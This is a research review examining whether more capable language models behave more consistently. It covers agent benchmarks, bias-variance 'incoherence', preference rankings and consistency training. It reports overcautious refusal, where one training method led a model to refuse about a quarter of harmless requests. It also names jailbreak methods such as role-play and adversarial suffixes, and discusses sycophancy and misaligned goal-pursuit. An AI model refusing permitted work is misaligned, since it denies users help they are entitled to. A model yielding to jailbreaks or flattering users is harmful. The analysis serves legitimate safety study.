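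Banerjee and Raichura (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, asked whether an agent approaches different tasks in a similar way. They analysed about 9,000 attempts by six agents to fix software bugs. They described each attempt by 12 features, such as its number of steps and its share of errors, and trained a program to predict success from them. For each attempt, they calculated how much each feature raised or lowered the prediction. These amounts are called attributions, and an agent's consistency score is the average similarity between the attributions for each pair of its attempts.

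GPT-4o fixed 25% of its bugs and had a consistency score of 0.81, while an agent based on Llama 405B fixed 26% and had a consistency score of 0.07. At first sight, the two were about equally successful but differed greatly in consistency.

When Banerjee and Raichura compared the features themselves instead of the attributions, the commercial models no longer scored better than the open ones, and all six agents scored between 0.28 and 0.54. Banerjee and Raichura conclude that the attributions capture a signal that the raw features miss, but the attributions could also exaggerate small differences. For example, if the program has learned that attempts with fewer than 50 steps usually succeed, the number of steps would push its prediction up for an attempt of 49 steps and down for a nearly identical attempt of 51. An agent whose attempts all take about 50 steps could then look much less consistent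 than one whose attempts range from 5 to 45 steps.

The comparison has other weaknesses, most of which Banerjee and Raichura acknowledge. GPT-4o contributed only 116 attempts. All the Llama agents used the same supporting software, so its effects can't be separated from those of the models. The prediction program was trained on all six agents together and may partly have learned to recognise them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lower on repeated attempts at the same bug (0.56) than on attempts at different bugs (0.77). This is odd for a measure of consistency, but it may be due to which bugs had repeated attempts.

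The score also doesn't measure consistency as invariance, because a new bug is a relevant change. A good programmer might search widely for one bug and go straight to the faulty line for another, so using the same approach for both could be a weakness. The study is therefore weak evidence that consistency and capability are separate, and Mehta's temperature experiment is better evidence, despite its size.

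### Would enough capability make consistency redundant?

The arithmetic behind the argument for redundancy is correct. At 99% accuracy, outcome consistency is at least 0.96, so measuring it adds little to what accuracy already shows. Rabanser and colleagues reply that models are still far from that accuracy on realistic tasks.

Longer jobs strengthen the case for measuring consistency separately. If an agent completes each step correctly 99% of the time, and one failed step ruins the job, it will complete a job of 50 independent steps only about 61% of the time. At 61% accuracy, outcome consistency can be lower than 0.05. A model can therefore be very erratic on the whole job even when it is so accurate on single steps that testing its consistency there seems pointless. If companies give better models longer jobs, the models' consistency may still have to be measured separately.

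But this reply would no longer be convincing if models became almost perfect on the long jobs too. A more lasting objection is that many questions have no agreed answer, such as who was at fault in a quarrel or how much of a copyrighted book a model may quote. Greater accuracy can't make a model more consistent on these questions, so a model could get every exam question right and still give two users opposite verdicts on the same quarrel.

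Supporters of the redundancy argument could answer that a truly capable model would also be right under every wording and after every objection. But a score from one wording and one run can't show that a model meets this standard. Testers would still have to reword the questions, repeat them and argue with the answers, which is how they measure consistency.

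## Are more capable models more consistent?

If consistency improves with capability, newer and larger models should be more consistent than older and smaller ones. Some evidence fits this. Newer models held on to basic facts for longer when Sokol and colleagues argued with them, and larger models gave steadier ratings on the personality questionnaires that Tosato and colleagues used. But among studies that looked for a general trend, one found hardly any improvement, one found an improvement only on easy questions, and one found a clear improvement.

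### Two years of progress in agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent talks to a customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. An earlier review had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

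Each agent attempted each task five times under identical conditions, and again with five rewordings of the instructions. In separate tests, the researchers made tools fail at random or changed the format of the data, for example from "14:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only a little. The gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Some of this gain may only reflect higher accuracy, which tends to improve the Brier score included in the overall reliability score.

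Some parts of reliability improved more than others. Calibration got noticeably better, especially in Claude models, and newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity. But a model that always reports its average success rate is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't show which tasks it failed. The ability to report lower confidence on failures than on successes improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

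Consistency improved little, and even the newest agents often solved a task on one run and failed it on another. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but in a different order, and their use of computing resources on GAIA varied widely.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more. The way outcome consistency is measured may also explain part of the result, since an agent that fails almost every task scores high. On GAIA, some agents were more consistent on harder tasks, probably because they reliably failed them. Larger models were still more reliable overall on average, because calibration and robustness generally improved with size.

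The test settings may have hidden some progress in consistency. The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting, so those models ran with their providers' defaults. The newer reasoning models may therefore have sampled more randomly than the older models.

Using only five runs also makes differences in outcome consistency look about a fifth smaller, which isn't enough to hide a large improvement. A bigger problem is that τ-bench has only 26 tasks. If scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of about 0.4, two models could differ by roughly 0.2 by chance, compared with about 0.09 on GAIA.

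Rabanser and colleagues list further limits. The two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and each agent ran on only one set of supporting software per benchmark. A model judged the rule violations. Setting the temperature to zero may also overstate the consistency users get, because some agents are most accurate at a higher temperature.

### How much of the error is random?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked only at what happens when models go wrong. They wanted to know whether a model repeats the same mistake or makes different ones. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would repeat itself, whereas erratic failures would look more like industrial accidents. They divided a model's error into two parts:

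$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the average squared distance between its individual answers and their average. The share of the error that comes from variance is the error-incoherence:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{total variance over all questions}}{\text{total error over all questions}}$$

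It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers scatter around the right one.

Suppose two models repeatedly estimate the length of a bridge that is 100 metres long. Each gives two different answers, equally often.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers (metres) | 104 and 116 | 98 and 106 |
| Average answer | 110 | 102 |
| Squared bias | 100 | 4 |
| Variance | 36 | 16 |
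| Error | 136 | 20 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.26 | 0.80 |

The newer model's answers are closer to the truth and to each other, so any user would call it more accurate and more consistent. But its error-incoherence is three times as high as the older model's, because its bias shrank even more than its variance.

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues applied the same idea to probabilities:

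$$\text{error} = D(y\,\|\,\bar f) + \text{average of } D(\bar f\,\|\,f)$$

Here $y$ puts all the probability on the right answer, $f$ is the set of probabilities the model gives on one run, and $\bar f$ is a kind of average over the runs. $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Suppose there are two options, and the model gives the right one a probability of 90% on half of its runs and 10% on the other half. Then $\bar f$ is 50% for each option, the bias term is 0.69 and the variance term is 0.51, so the error-incoherence is 0.42.

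The researchers collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen 3 family. On GPQA and MMLU, they also changed the example questions in the prompt from one sample to the next, so the variance on those benchmarks reflects the changed examples as well as sampling.

Error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models wrote more reasoning or took more actions, whether the questions concerned science, software bugs or the models' own attitudes to safety. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so difficulty could be the cause. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median amount of reasoning. The two halves had similar accuracy, but the half with more reasoning had higher error-incoherence.

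That still doesn't show that long reasoning makes a model erratic. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* points out that a short argument may support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support more. The pattern would then come from the questions, not the models. A model might also write more on runs where it is already undecided between options. The Hot Mess paper contains some evidence for this second explanation. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself were the cause, error-incoherence should have risen.

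Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen 3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU and found that the effect of model size on error-incoherence depended on question difficulty. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose as model size increased, though the trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors at every difficulty level, but on the hardest questions their bias fell faster than their variance.

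Averaging several answers reduces variance but does not change bias. With o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged. If the newer bridge model averaged four estimates each time, its variance would drop from 16 to 4, its error from 20 to 8 and its error-incoherence from 0.80 to 0.50. Averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

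### The dispute over "incoherence"

The first version of *The Hot Mess of AI* called its measure simply "incoherence", and the conference abstract still does. Readers could easily take this to mean that larger models are more muddled. In *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM objects that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score as almost completely incoherent even though it is rarely wrong. A broken program that always gives the same answer would score as perfectly coherent.

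RobertM also argues that the paper's summary is selective, because in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, error-incoherence fell with model size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group.

Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that two of its three kinds of experiment on size show a robust increase in incoherence. In one, a survey, some people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. In the other, small networks learned to imitate a mathematical procedure for finding the lowest point of a curved surface, and bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew.

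These two experiments are the least similar to a language model at work. The survey measured people's opinions, which may depend more on how complicated a company looks from outside than on how consistently it acts. For language models answering questions, the evidence is mixed, and Sohl-Dickstein accepts that the relationship between consistency and intelligence is complex. He is much more confident in the link between consistency and task length.

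Sohl-Dickstein revised the accompanying blog post to clarify that the measure covers only the share of error due to variance, not the overall error rate or the consistency of successful runs. A co-author agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for very advanced AI, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The current paper uses "error-incoherence".

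RobertM's other main objection is that the benchmarks can't distinguish the worrying bias of a misaligned system from the bias of a model that always misreads a certain kind of question. A small model that does this has a large bias but isn't pursuing a goal, so a falling bias may only mean that larger models know more. Variance may also mix different kinds of failure. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that it combines at least three, with different causes and remedies.

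### Do a model's choices form a ranking?

The clearest improvement in consistency with scale comes from a study of preferences, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, or a 10% fall in global poverty. The model had to reply "A" or "B" to show which it preferred. For most experiments the researchers asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1, and they swapped the order of the options.

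Mazeika and colleagues first tested whether models' preferences formed cycles. A model that prefers a kayak to a horse, the horse to $10, and the $10 to the kayak has no consistent ranking of the three. They drew random sets of three outcomes and calculated how often the preferences formed a cycle. Cycles were less common in more capable models, and occurred in less than 1% of cases for the largest.

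Cycles don't require strange values, because random variation can also produce them. Suppose a model has a fixed ranking of three outcomes but follows it only with probability $q$ each time it chooses. The chance that its three choices form a cycle is

$$q^2(1-q) + q(1-q)^2 = q(1-q)$$

Suppose a model ranks three options and, in each pairwise comparison, independently picks the higher-ranked one with probability $q$. The chance that its three choices form a cycle is $q(1-q)$, which is also the variance that outcome consistency is based on. This chance is 25% at $q = 0.5$, where the model chooses at random, 9% at 0.9, and about 1% at 0.99. A fall in cycles could therefore mean that larger models have better-organised values, or only that they make each choice with less noise.

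The second test asked whether one scale of utility could account for all the choices. Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and modelled the probability that $x$ beats $y$ as

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts a distance on the normal curve into a probability. If the kayak has an average utility of 1.2, the horse has 0.2 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the kayak about 84% of the time. The researchers fitted these numbers to some of the choices and used them to predict others. The predictions were more accurate for more capable models.

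This accuracy figure counts only the more frequent choice in each pair. A model that picks the kayak on 55% of runs fits a ranking with the kayak on top, although two of its runs would disagree almost half the time. The fit therefore shows that average choices are orderly, but it is little evidence that individual runs agree. Mazeika and colleagues did find separately that larger models chose more decisively, which would make their runs agree more often.

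### Framing and forced choice

Both tests depend on a forced choice between two letters. Röttger and colleagues showed with political questions that a model can take one position when it must pick an option and another when it writes freely. Mazeika and colleagues partly addressed this problem with open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. That is far above chance when there are many paintings, but a substantial minority of answers did not match the utilities' predictions.

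Further checks tested whether the utilities stayed similar when the language, punctuation, phrasing or option labels changed, and when a long software task came before the question. The correlations were high, which is good evidence that the utilities are stable in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The checks covered only those two models, so they can't show whether resistance to framing grows with scale.

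The wording of a prompt can create an apparent difference between models. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment that asked OpenAI models "Should I pull the lever?" in a runaway trolley dilemma. That question can invite refusals or flattery because it asks for advice. With a reworded prompt, GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer 99 to 100% of the time, as the reasoning models did. All four models in the study then agreed, so the apparent effect of reasoning on this dilemma came from the prompt.

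The order of the options also affects measured consistency. If a model always picks option A, each outcome wins whenever it comes first. Averaging over both orders then makes the model look indifferent between the outcomes, although it is responding to their order. If the order is random and each pair appears once, the same model behaves like one that chooses by coin toss and produces cycles 25% of the time. Some of the improvement with scale could therefore arise because weaker models tend to favour one position.

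*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) tested 20 newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It offered each model two pieces of work and had it start on the one it chose, rather than asking about imaginary outcomes. One set of work consisted of 200 Quora-style questions, and the other had 180 professional tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of paid work.

On the Quora set, more capable models again had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle. Excluding the six models with a strong position bias weakened the correlation to −0.60 and the rank correlation from −0.65 to −0.43, the latter no longer statistically significant. On GDPval, the correlation without such models was only −0.25. With 13 models left, this estimate is compatible with true values from about −0.70 to 0.35, so it neither confirms the trend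 nor rules it out.

Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results, because a model whose preferences go in circles is incoherent whatever the reason. That is fair if the question is whether a user can rely on the model's choices. But a preference for the letter A is hardly a value, so the unfiltered results are less convincing as support for the claim that value systems emerge with scale.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the utility test on seven recent models, with outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and subject. The small Qwen3.5-9B scored 93.6%, about the same as the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 at 93.4%. Most current models may be near the ceiling of this test, in which case it can no longer show whether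 further gains in capability make models more consistent.

A coherent ranking may also have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman tried using the preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty described their later actions much better than their stated preferences did.

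Amounts are a harder test of consistency than rankings. If someone would pay $50 for a bag and $30 for a hat, they should pay $20 to exchange the hat for the bag. A model could rank the bag above the hat every time and still give amounts that break this rule. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, described a person's tastes to models, asked them for such amounts on that person's behalf, and concluded that no single utility function could represent the answers faithfully. The models were judging somebody else's preferences, so these results don't contradict those of Mazeika and colleagues.

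### Why the answers differ

The studies use "consistent" for different things.

| Study | What stays fixed | What varies | What counts as consistent | Trend in more capable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | The task | The run and, in separate tests, the wording, tool faults and data format | Uniform success or failure, similar actions and similar cost | Little change |
| Hägele and colleagues | The question | The random draws and, in some tests, the examples in the prompt | Errors that repeat | More consistent on easy questions, level or less consistent on hard ones |
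| Mazeika and colleagues | The list of outcomes | The pair on offer, its order and the run | Choices that fit one ranking | More consistent |
| Wang and colleagues | The set of tasks | The pair on offer and its order | Choices without cycles | More consistent, but less clearly without position-biased models |

The first two results are easier to reconcile than they look. Suppose a test has only two outcomes, pass and fail, and a model passes with probability $p$. Its squared bias is $(1-p)^2$, its variance is $p(1-p)$, and the two add up to $1-p$, the failure rate. Averaging over all the tests gives

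$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{1-C_{\text{out}}}{4(1-a)}$$

where $C_{\text{out}}$ is the outcome consistency and $a$ is the average accuracy. If accuracy rises from 50% to 75% while outcome consistency stays at 0.60, error-incoherence doubles from 0.20 to 0.40. If outcome consistency also improves, from 0.60 to 0.70, error-incoherence still rises from 0.20 to 0.30.

So a rise in error-incoherence doesn't imply that a model has become less consistent between runs. A better model makes fewer errors, so whatever variation remains is divided by a smaller number. The formula applies to the unit tests that Hägele and colleagues used for software bugs. For multiple-choice questions, they used the version with probabilities, where the relationship is less exact, but they report similar patterns under other definitions, including squared error.

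Task difficulty explains another part of the difference. As a model improves, it may go from always failing a hard task to sometimes passing it, and later to always passing it. Its results on that task become less consistent before they become more consistent. A benchmark with many tasks that the model sometimes passes will show little or no gain in consistency while accuracy rises, which may have happened on GAIA. Models are closer to always passing the easy questions in *The Hot Mess of AI*.

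The preference study has no right answers, so this arithmetic doesn't apply to it. Its models also had far fewer chances to diverge, because choosing a letter takes one token, whereas an agent on GAIA may make dozens of decisions, each of which affects the next. A model could become more consistent at each decision and still take different steps in a long task each time.

The studies also define "more capable" differently. Rabanser and colleagues followed models by release date and accuracy, Hägele and colleagues compared sizes within one family, and Mazeika and colleagues used MMLU scores. Newer models differ from older ones in post-training as well as size, so a trend over time can't show which affected consistency.

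The studies support the claim that more capable models are more consistent on short choices and on questions that have become easy for them. There is no good evidence yet of a comparable gain on long tasks near the limit of their ability.

### What time horizons measure

One commenter on *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* thought it ridiculous that agents could become less coherent as they become more capable, when companies are competing to do well on METR's test of long tasks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, reports a time horizon for each model. A model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has a predicted success rate of 50% on tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the predicted success rate is 80%.

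METR calculates both from a curve that relates success to task length. One way to write such a curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $b$ controls how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. If $h$ is eight hours and $b$ is 1, the 80% horizon is two hours, because $1/(1+2/8) = 0.8$.

The curve combines results from many tasks, so an 80% horizon of two hours does not mean that an agent given the same two-hour task five times would succeed four times. An invented model, Ash, that always solves the same four tasks in five could have the same 80% horizon as another, Birch, that solves every task four times in five.

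The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons doesn't distinguish these agents either, because it depends on $b$, which describes how success changes from shorter tasks to longer ones. The time a person needs is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model. A two-hour task in familiar code can be much easier for a model than a two-hour task involving an obscure file format. Many failures at a given length therefore probably come from tasks the agent almost never completes, rather than from bad luck on tasks it usually solves.

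Longer horizons show that agents complete long tasks more often than before, which requires fewer unrecovered mistakes within a run. They don't show whether an agent would succeed again on the same task. To measure that, METR would have to report success rates for individual tasks over repeated runs, and compare models on tasks that each of them sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

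## Can a model be trained to be more consistent, and does that improve its judgment?

*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes at length the stable character and values that Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the document directly in training, to produce synthetic data and to rank responses.

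Anthropic wants Claude's values to stay stable in creative writing, philosophy, technical work and emotional conversations, even when a user keeps pressing it or sets up a role-play to change them. It also wants Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. But Claude's tone should adapt, becoming more playful in casual chat and more precise in technical discussion. Companies that build products on Claude can also change some of its defaults, such as not volunteering political opinions.

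Anthropic wants Claude to treat moral questions as open, and it wants to know if Claude comes to disagree with the constitution after reflection. A model that never changed its moral views would therefore be too consistent. Anthropic also believes that a stable identity is "likely to correlate with positive character traits", but experiments so far give this only limited support.

### Training a model to ignore a cue

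Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two ways of training a model to ignore irrelevant parts of a prompt. One matches the model's outputs, using a method from earlier work by Chua and colleagues:

1. Take a clean prompt, such as "What is 2 + 2? (A) 5 (B) 4".
2. Let the model answer it, and save the answer.
3. Add an irrelevant cue, such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?"
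4. Train the model to give the saved answer to the prompt with the cue.

The training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid \text{prompt with cue},\ y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

where $y_t$ is the saved answer's token at position $t$. If the cue has lowered the probability of "B" to 0.2, that token adds 1.61 to the sum. Raising the probability to 0.9 reduces this to 0.11. Nobody has to tell the model that B is right, because the model supplies its own target.

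The other method matches activations. It uses only the prompts and minimises

$$\text{average over } t \text{ and } l \text{ of } \left\| h_{t,l}(\text{prompt with cue}) - h^{\text{start}}_{t,l}(\text{clean prompt}) \right\|^2$$

where $h_{t,l}$ is the activation at position $t$ in layer $l$, and "start" refers to the model before training. Irpan and colleagues compared only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because matching every position made the training go wrong. Unlike limiting activations along the Assistant Axis, which acts while a model runs, this method changes the weights.

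Before training, the researchers checked whether matching activations could work. They copied the activations from the clean prompt into Gemma 2 2B while it processed the prompt with the cue. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. That is about as high as the figure could go, because Gemma 2 2B gets 39% of these four-option questions wrong even without the cue. If those mistakes were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would pick any particular one 13% of the time.

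The table shows the results of training, with all figures in per cent. MMLU accuracy is for questions without a cue.

| Model | Avoids user's wrong answer: before | Output matching | Activation matching | MMLU accuracy: before | Output matching | Activation matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
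| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

Both methods clearly reduced sycophancy in the four Gemma models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most capable model in the study, gained much less. Activation matching improved its score by 0.7 percentage points, which is within the margin of error, and lowered its MMLU accuracy by 2.5 points. Output matching did better. By the same reasoning as for Gemma 2 2B, a fully consistent Gemini would avoid the user's answer about 97% of the time, and output matching closed roughly 30% of the gap between Gemini's original score and that figure. Gemini's thinking mode was off throughout, so the results may differ for a model that reasons before answering.

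Training the model on its own answers also mattered. When the researchers trained Gemini on answers GPT-3.5 had written for the same purpose, its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

### Jailbreaks and harmless requests

For jailbreaks, the clean prompt was a harmful request, and the cue was a role-play, an adversarial prefix or suffix, or a long list of innocent requests around the harmful one. Irpan and colleagues kept only the cases where the model refused the clean request but complied with the disguised one. They then tested the trained models on other harmful requests and on harmless requests that look harmful. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

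| Test | Before | Output matching | Activation matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that succeeded (ClearHarm) | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Jailbreaks that succeeded (WildguardTest) | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Harmless requests answered (WildJailbreak) | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

Output matching stopped most of the jailbreaks, but the model also refused about 27% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, up from 2%. The training data probably encouraged this, because every saved answer was a refusal and a model that refused everything would have fit the data perfectly. A model that answers a harmless question but refuses it inside a role-play is also inconsistent, so the training reduced one kind of inconsistency and increased another.

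Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples would solve the problem, but they didn't test this. They also found milder settings that reduced refusals but lost some of the safety gain. The two harmless sets contain only 86 and 105 requests, so the smaller drops under activation matching could be due to chance.

The two methods seem to change a model in different ways. In Gemma 3 4B, output matching moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, while activation matching barely raised the probability of the saved answers. Using both methods together on Gemini gave about the same results as output matching alone.

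### How the training can preserve a mistake

The saved answer can be wrong. Suppose a model says that February had 29 days in 1900, when it had 28, and the training adds a user's preference for 30 to the prompt. The target is still 29, so the model learns to repeat its mistake.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly when asked plainly, but only 60 when a user suggests a wrong answer. Consistency training that worked perfectly would raise the 60 to 80. That would be an improvement, but the training couldn't raise the score above 80 unless it had some other benefit. The model would also give the same 20 wrong answers with or without the suggestion, so a tester who looked for errors by checking whether suggestions changed the answers would no longer find them.

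The same thing can happen with safety. If a model complies with a harmful request when asked plainly, the training will teach it to comply however the request is disguised. Irpan and colleagues pointed out this risk and avoided it by removing requests that the model didn't already handle safely. To do the same for facts, developers would need to know which answers were right, which would make the method less appealing.

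The users in the sycophancy training always favoured a wrong answer, so a model could also learn to ignore users who are right. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to disregard too much of the prompt. Their MMLU test can't detect whether a model ignores correct suggestions, because its questions contain no suggestions. A better test would suggest the correct answer, with a reason, on questions the model gets wrong, and count how often the model changes a wrong answer to a right one as well as the reverse.

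### Separating facts, inferences and feelings

A developer can also try to make a model more consistent without training it. In *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, Lee and Park (2026) had models fill in a form before each decision. A student might write that an exam is on Friday, that a friend is probably angry, and that the situation feels unfair. The model would list the exam under "fact", the friend's anger under "heuristic" (anything inferred or assumed) and the sense of unfairness under "emotion", and then choose an action. The idea is that without the form, a model may treat a guess as a fact on one run but not on the next.

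Lee and Park tested 26 models on eight everyday dilemmas in Korean, usually with ten runs each. They converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how close the replies were to their average, where 1 means identical. In 12 newer models, the average similarity was 0.952 with a plain prompt and 0.974 with the form.

Nearly half of this gain came from having any form at all. Lee and Park also tried placebo forms, including one with slots for a colour, an animal and a food, and another with meaningless symbols. These scored about 0.962. The real form scored higher than all the placebos, but its advantage over the meaningless symbols wasn't statistically significant.

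The study's most striking figure is an 82% fall in the rate of changed decisions, from 0.385 to 0.069, between two conditions in which models used the form. The lower rate applies when the researchers included the model's earlier answer in the next prompt, where the model could simply repeat it. With a plain prompt and no form, the rate was 0.080. The form therefore made little difference when the earlier answer was carried forward, and led to far more changed decisions when it wasn't.

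Lee and Park suggest that consistency is a separate dimension from capability, but they say they did not measure capability directly. Their evidence is that models can do well on one of their consistency measures and badly on another. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, gave very similar replies across reruns but changed 82% of its decisions after seeing its earlier answer. The two measures therefore capture different things, but either could still be closely related to capability. The dilemmas also had no correct answers, so the study can't show whether the steadier decisions were better, and Lee and Park don't claim that they were.

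### Steadier moral verdicts

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) measured both consistency and the quality of moral judgment. They trained Gemma 4 4B, a small open model from Google, on 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature. A logic program checked that the two duties in each dilemma, as the researchers encoded them, couldn't both be fulfilled, so the model couldn't resolve the dilemma with a compromise.

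For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from each of five ethical perspectives. It then judged its own arguments by comparing all 28 pairs in each set of eight, in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Arguments that won more comparisons earned a higher reward, with a penalty for length. The researchers hoped that learning to argue well would teach the model to judge well.

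The table compares the model before and after training on material it hadn't seen.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas that changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice that was indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Conflicts in which the model sided with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Replies that accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
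| Fables matched to the right moral, from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model was more consistent and more direct, but it accepted the premises of users' questions slightly more often and understood fables slightly less well. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts may accept the user's premise because it is the easiest one available.

Fable accuracy is the most direct evidence about judgment, because each fable has a reference answer. It fell by 3.1 percentage points (95% interval 1.5 to 4.8), which is a small drop but probably not due to the choice of fables. The model scored its own replies for acceptance of the user's framing. A larger model's scores also showed a rise in acceptance, but the two sets of scores often differed on individual replies, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

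Siding with whoever tells the story is inconsistent, since the model supports one person in one telling and the opponent in the other. So part of the result is that the model's consistency when the options were reordered didn't carry over to changes of narrator. It also didn't carry over to every task that involved order. When the trained model judged pairs of arguments written by people, swapping the order of the arguments changed its preference in 38.5% of cases, up from 29.9% before training.

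The study is strong evidence that a model can become more consistent without gaining better judgment, but it doesn't show that making a model more consistent damages its judgment. Training rewarded argument quality, and the steadier verdicts were a side effect. In a variant that also applied the training to the model's reasoning, the verdicts were almost as steady, but fable accuracy fell by only about one point. However, that variant accepted users' framing even more often. All the results come from one small model, with a single training run for each of three setups.

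De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also made the original model more consistent without training, by placing four selected examples in its prompt. Only 2.1% of its verdicts then changed with the order of the options, so a developer who looked only at the order test would have chosen this version. It sided with the storyteller in 26.8% of conflicts, well below the trained model's 44.0%. But it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of replies, and it declared 32 of 587 easy dilemmas impossible to resolve, compared with 5 before the examples were added.

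### Can consistency replace an answer key?

For many questions, nobody can supply the right answers to train on. In a post shared on LessWrong, Caspar Oesterheld gives the example of whether insects are conscious. People who disagree about that can still agree on which answers are consistent with each other. A model should give the same probability when the question is reworded, and it shouldn't assign a higher probability to insects and crabs both being conscious than to insects being conscious. Software can generate many such pairs of questions and check the answers, so consistency could serve as a reward on questions where experts disagree. Oesterheld hopes this would make models reason more carefully about philosophical problems.

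He tested a first step, which was whether models that rate reworded arguments consistently are also better judges of arguments. The models scored critiques from an existing dataset, and their judging error depended on how often they ranked pairs of critiques wrongly. Oesterheld approved 398 slightly reworded critiques and collected 20 to 40 ratings of each version. He estimated the squared difference between a model's true average ratings for the two versions as

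$$(\bar x - \bar y)^2 - \frac{s_x^2 + s_y^2}{n}$$

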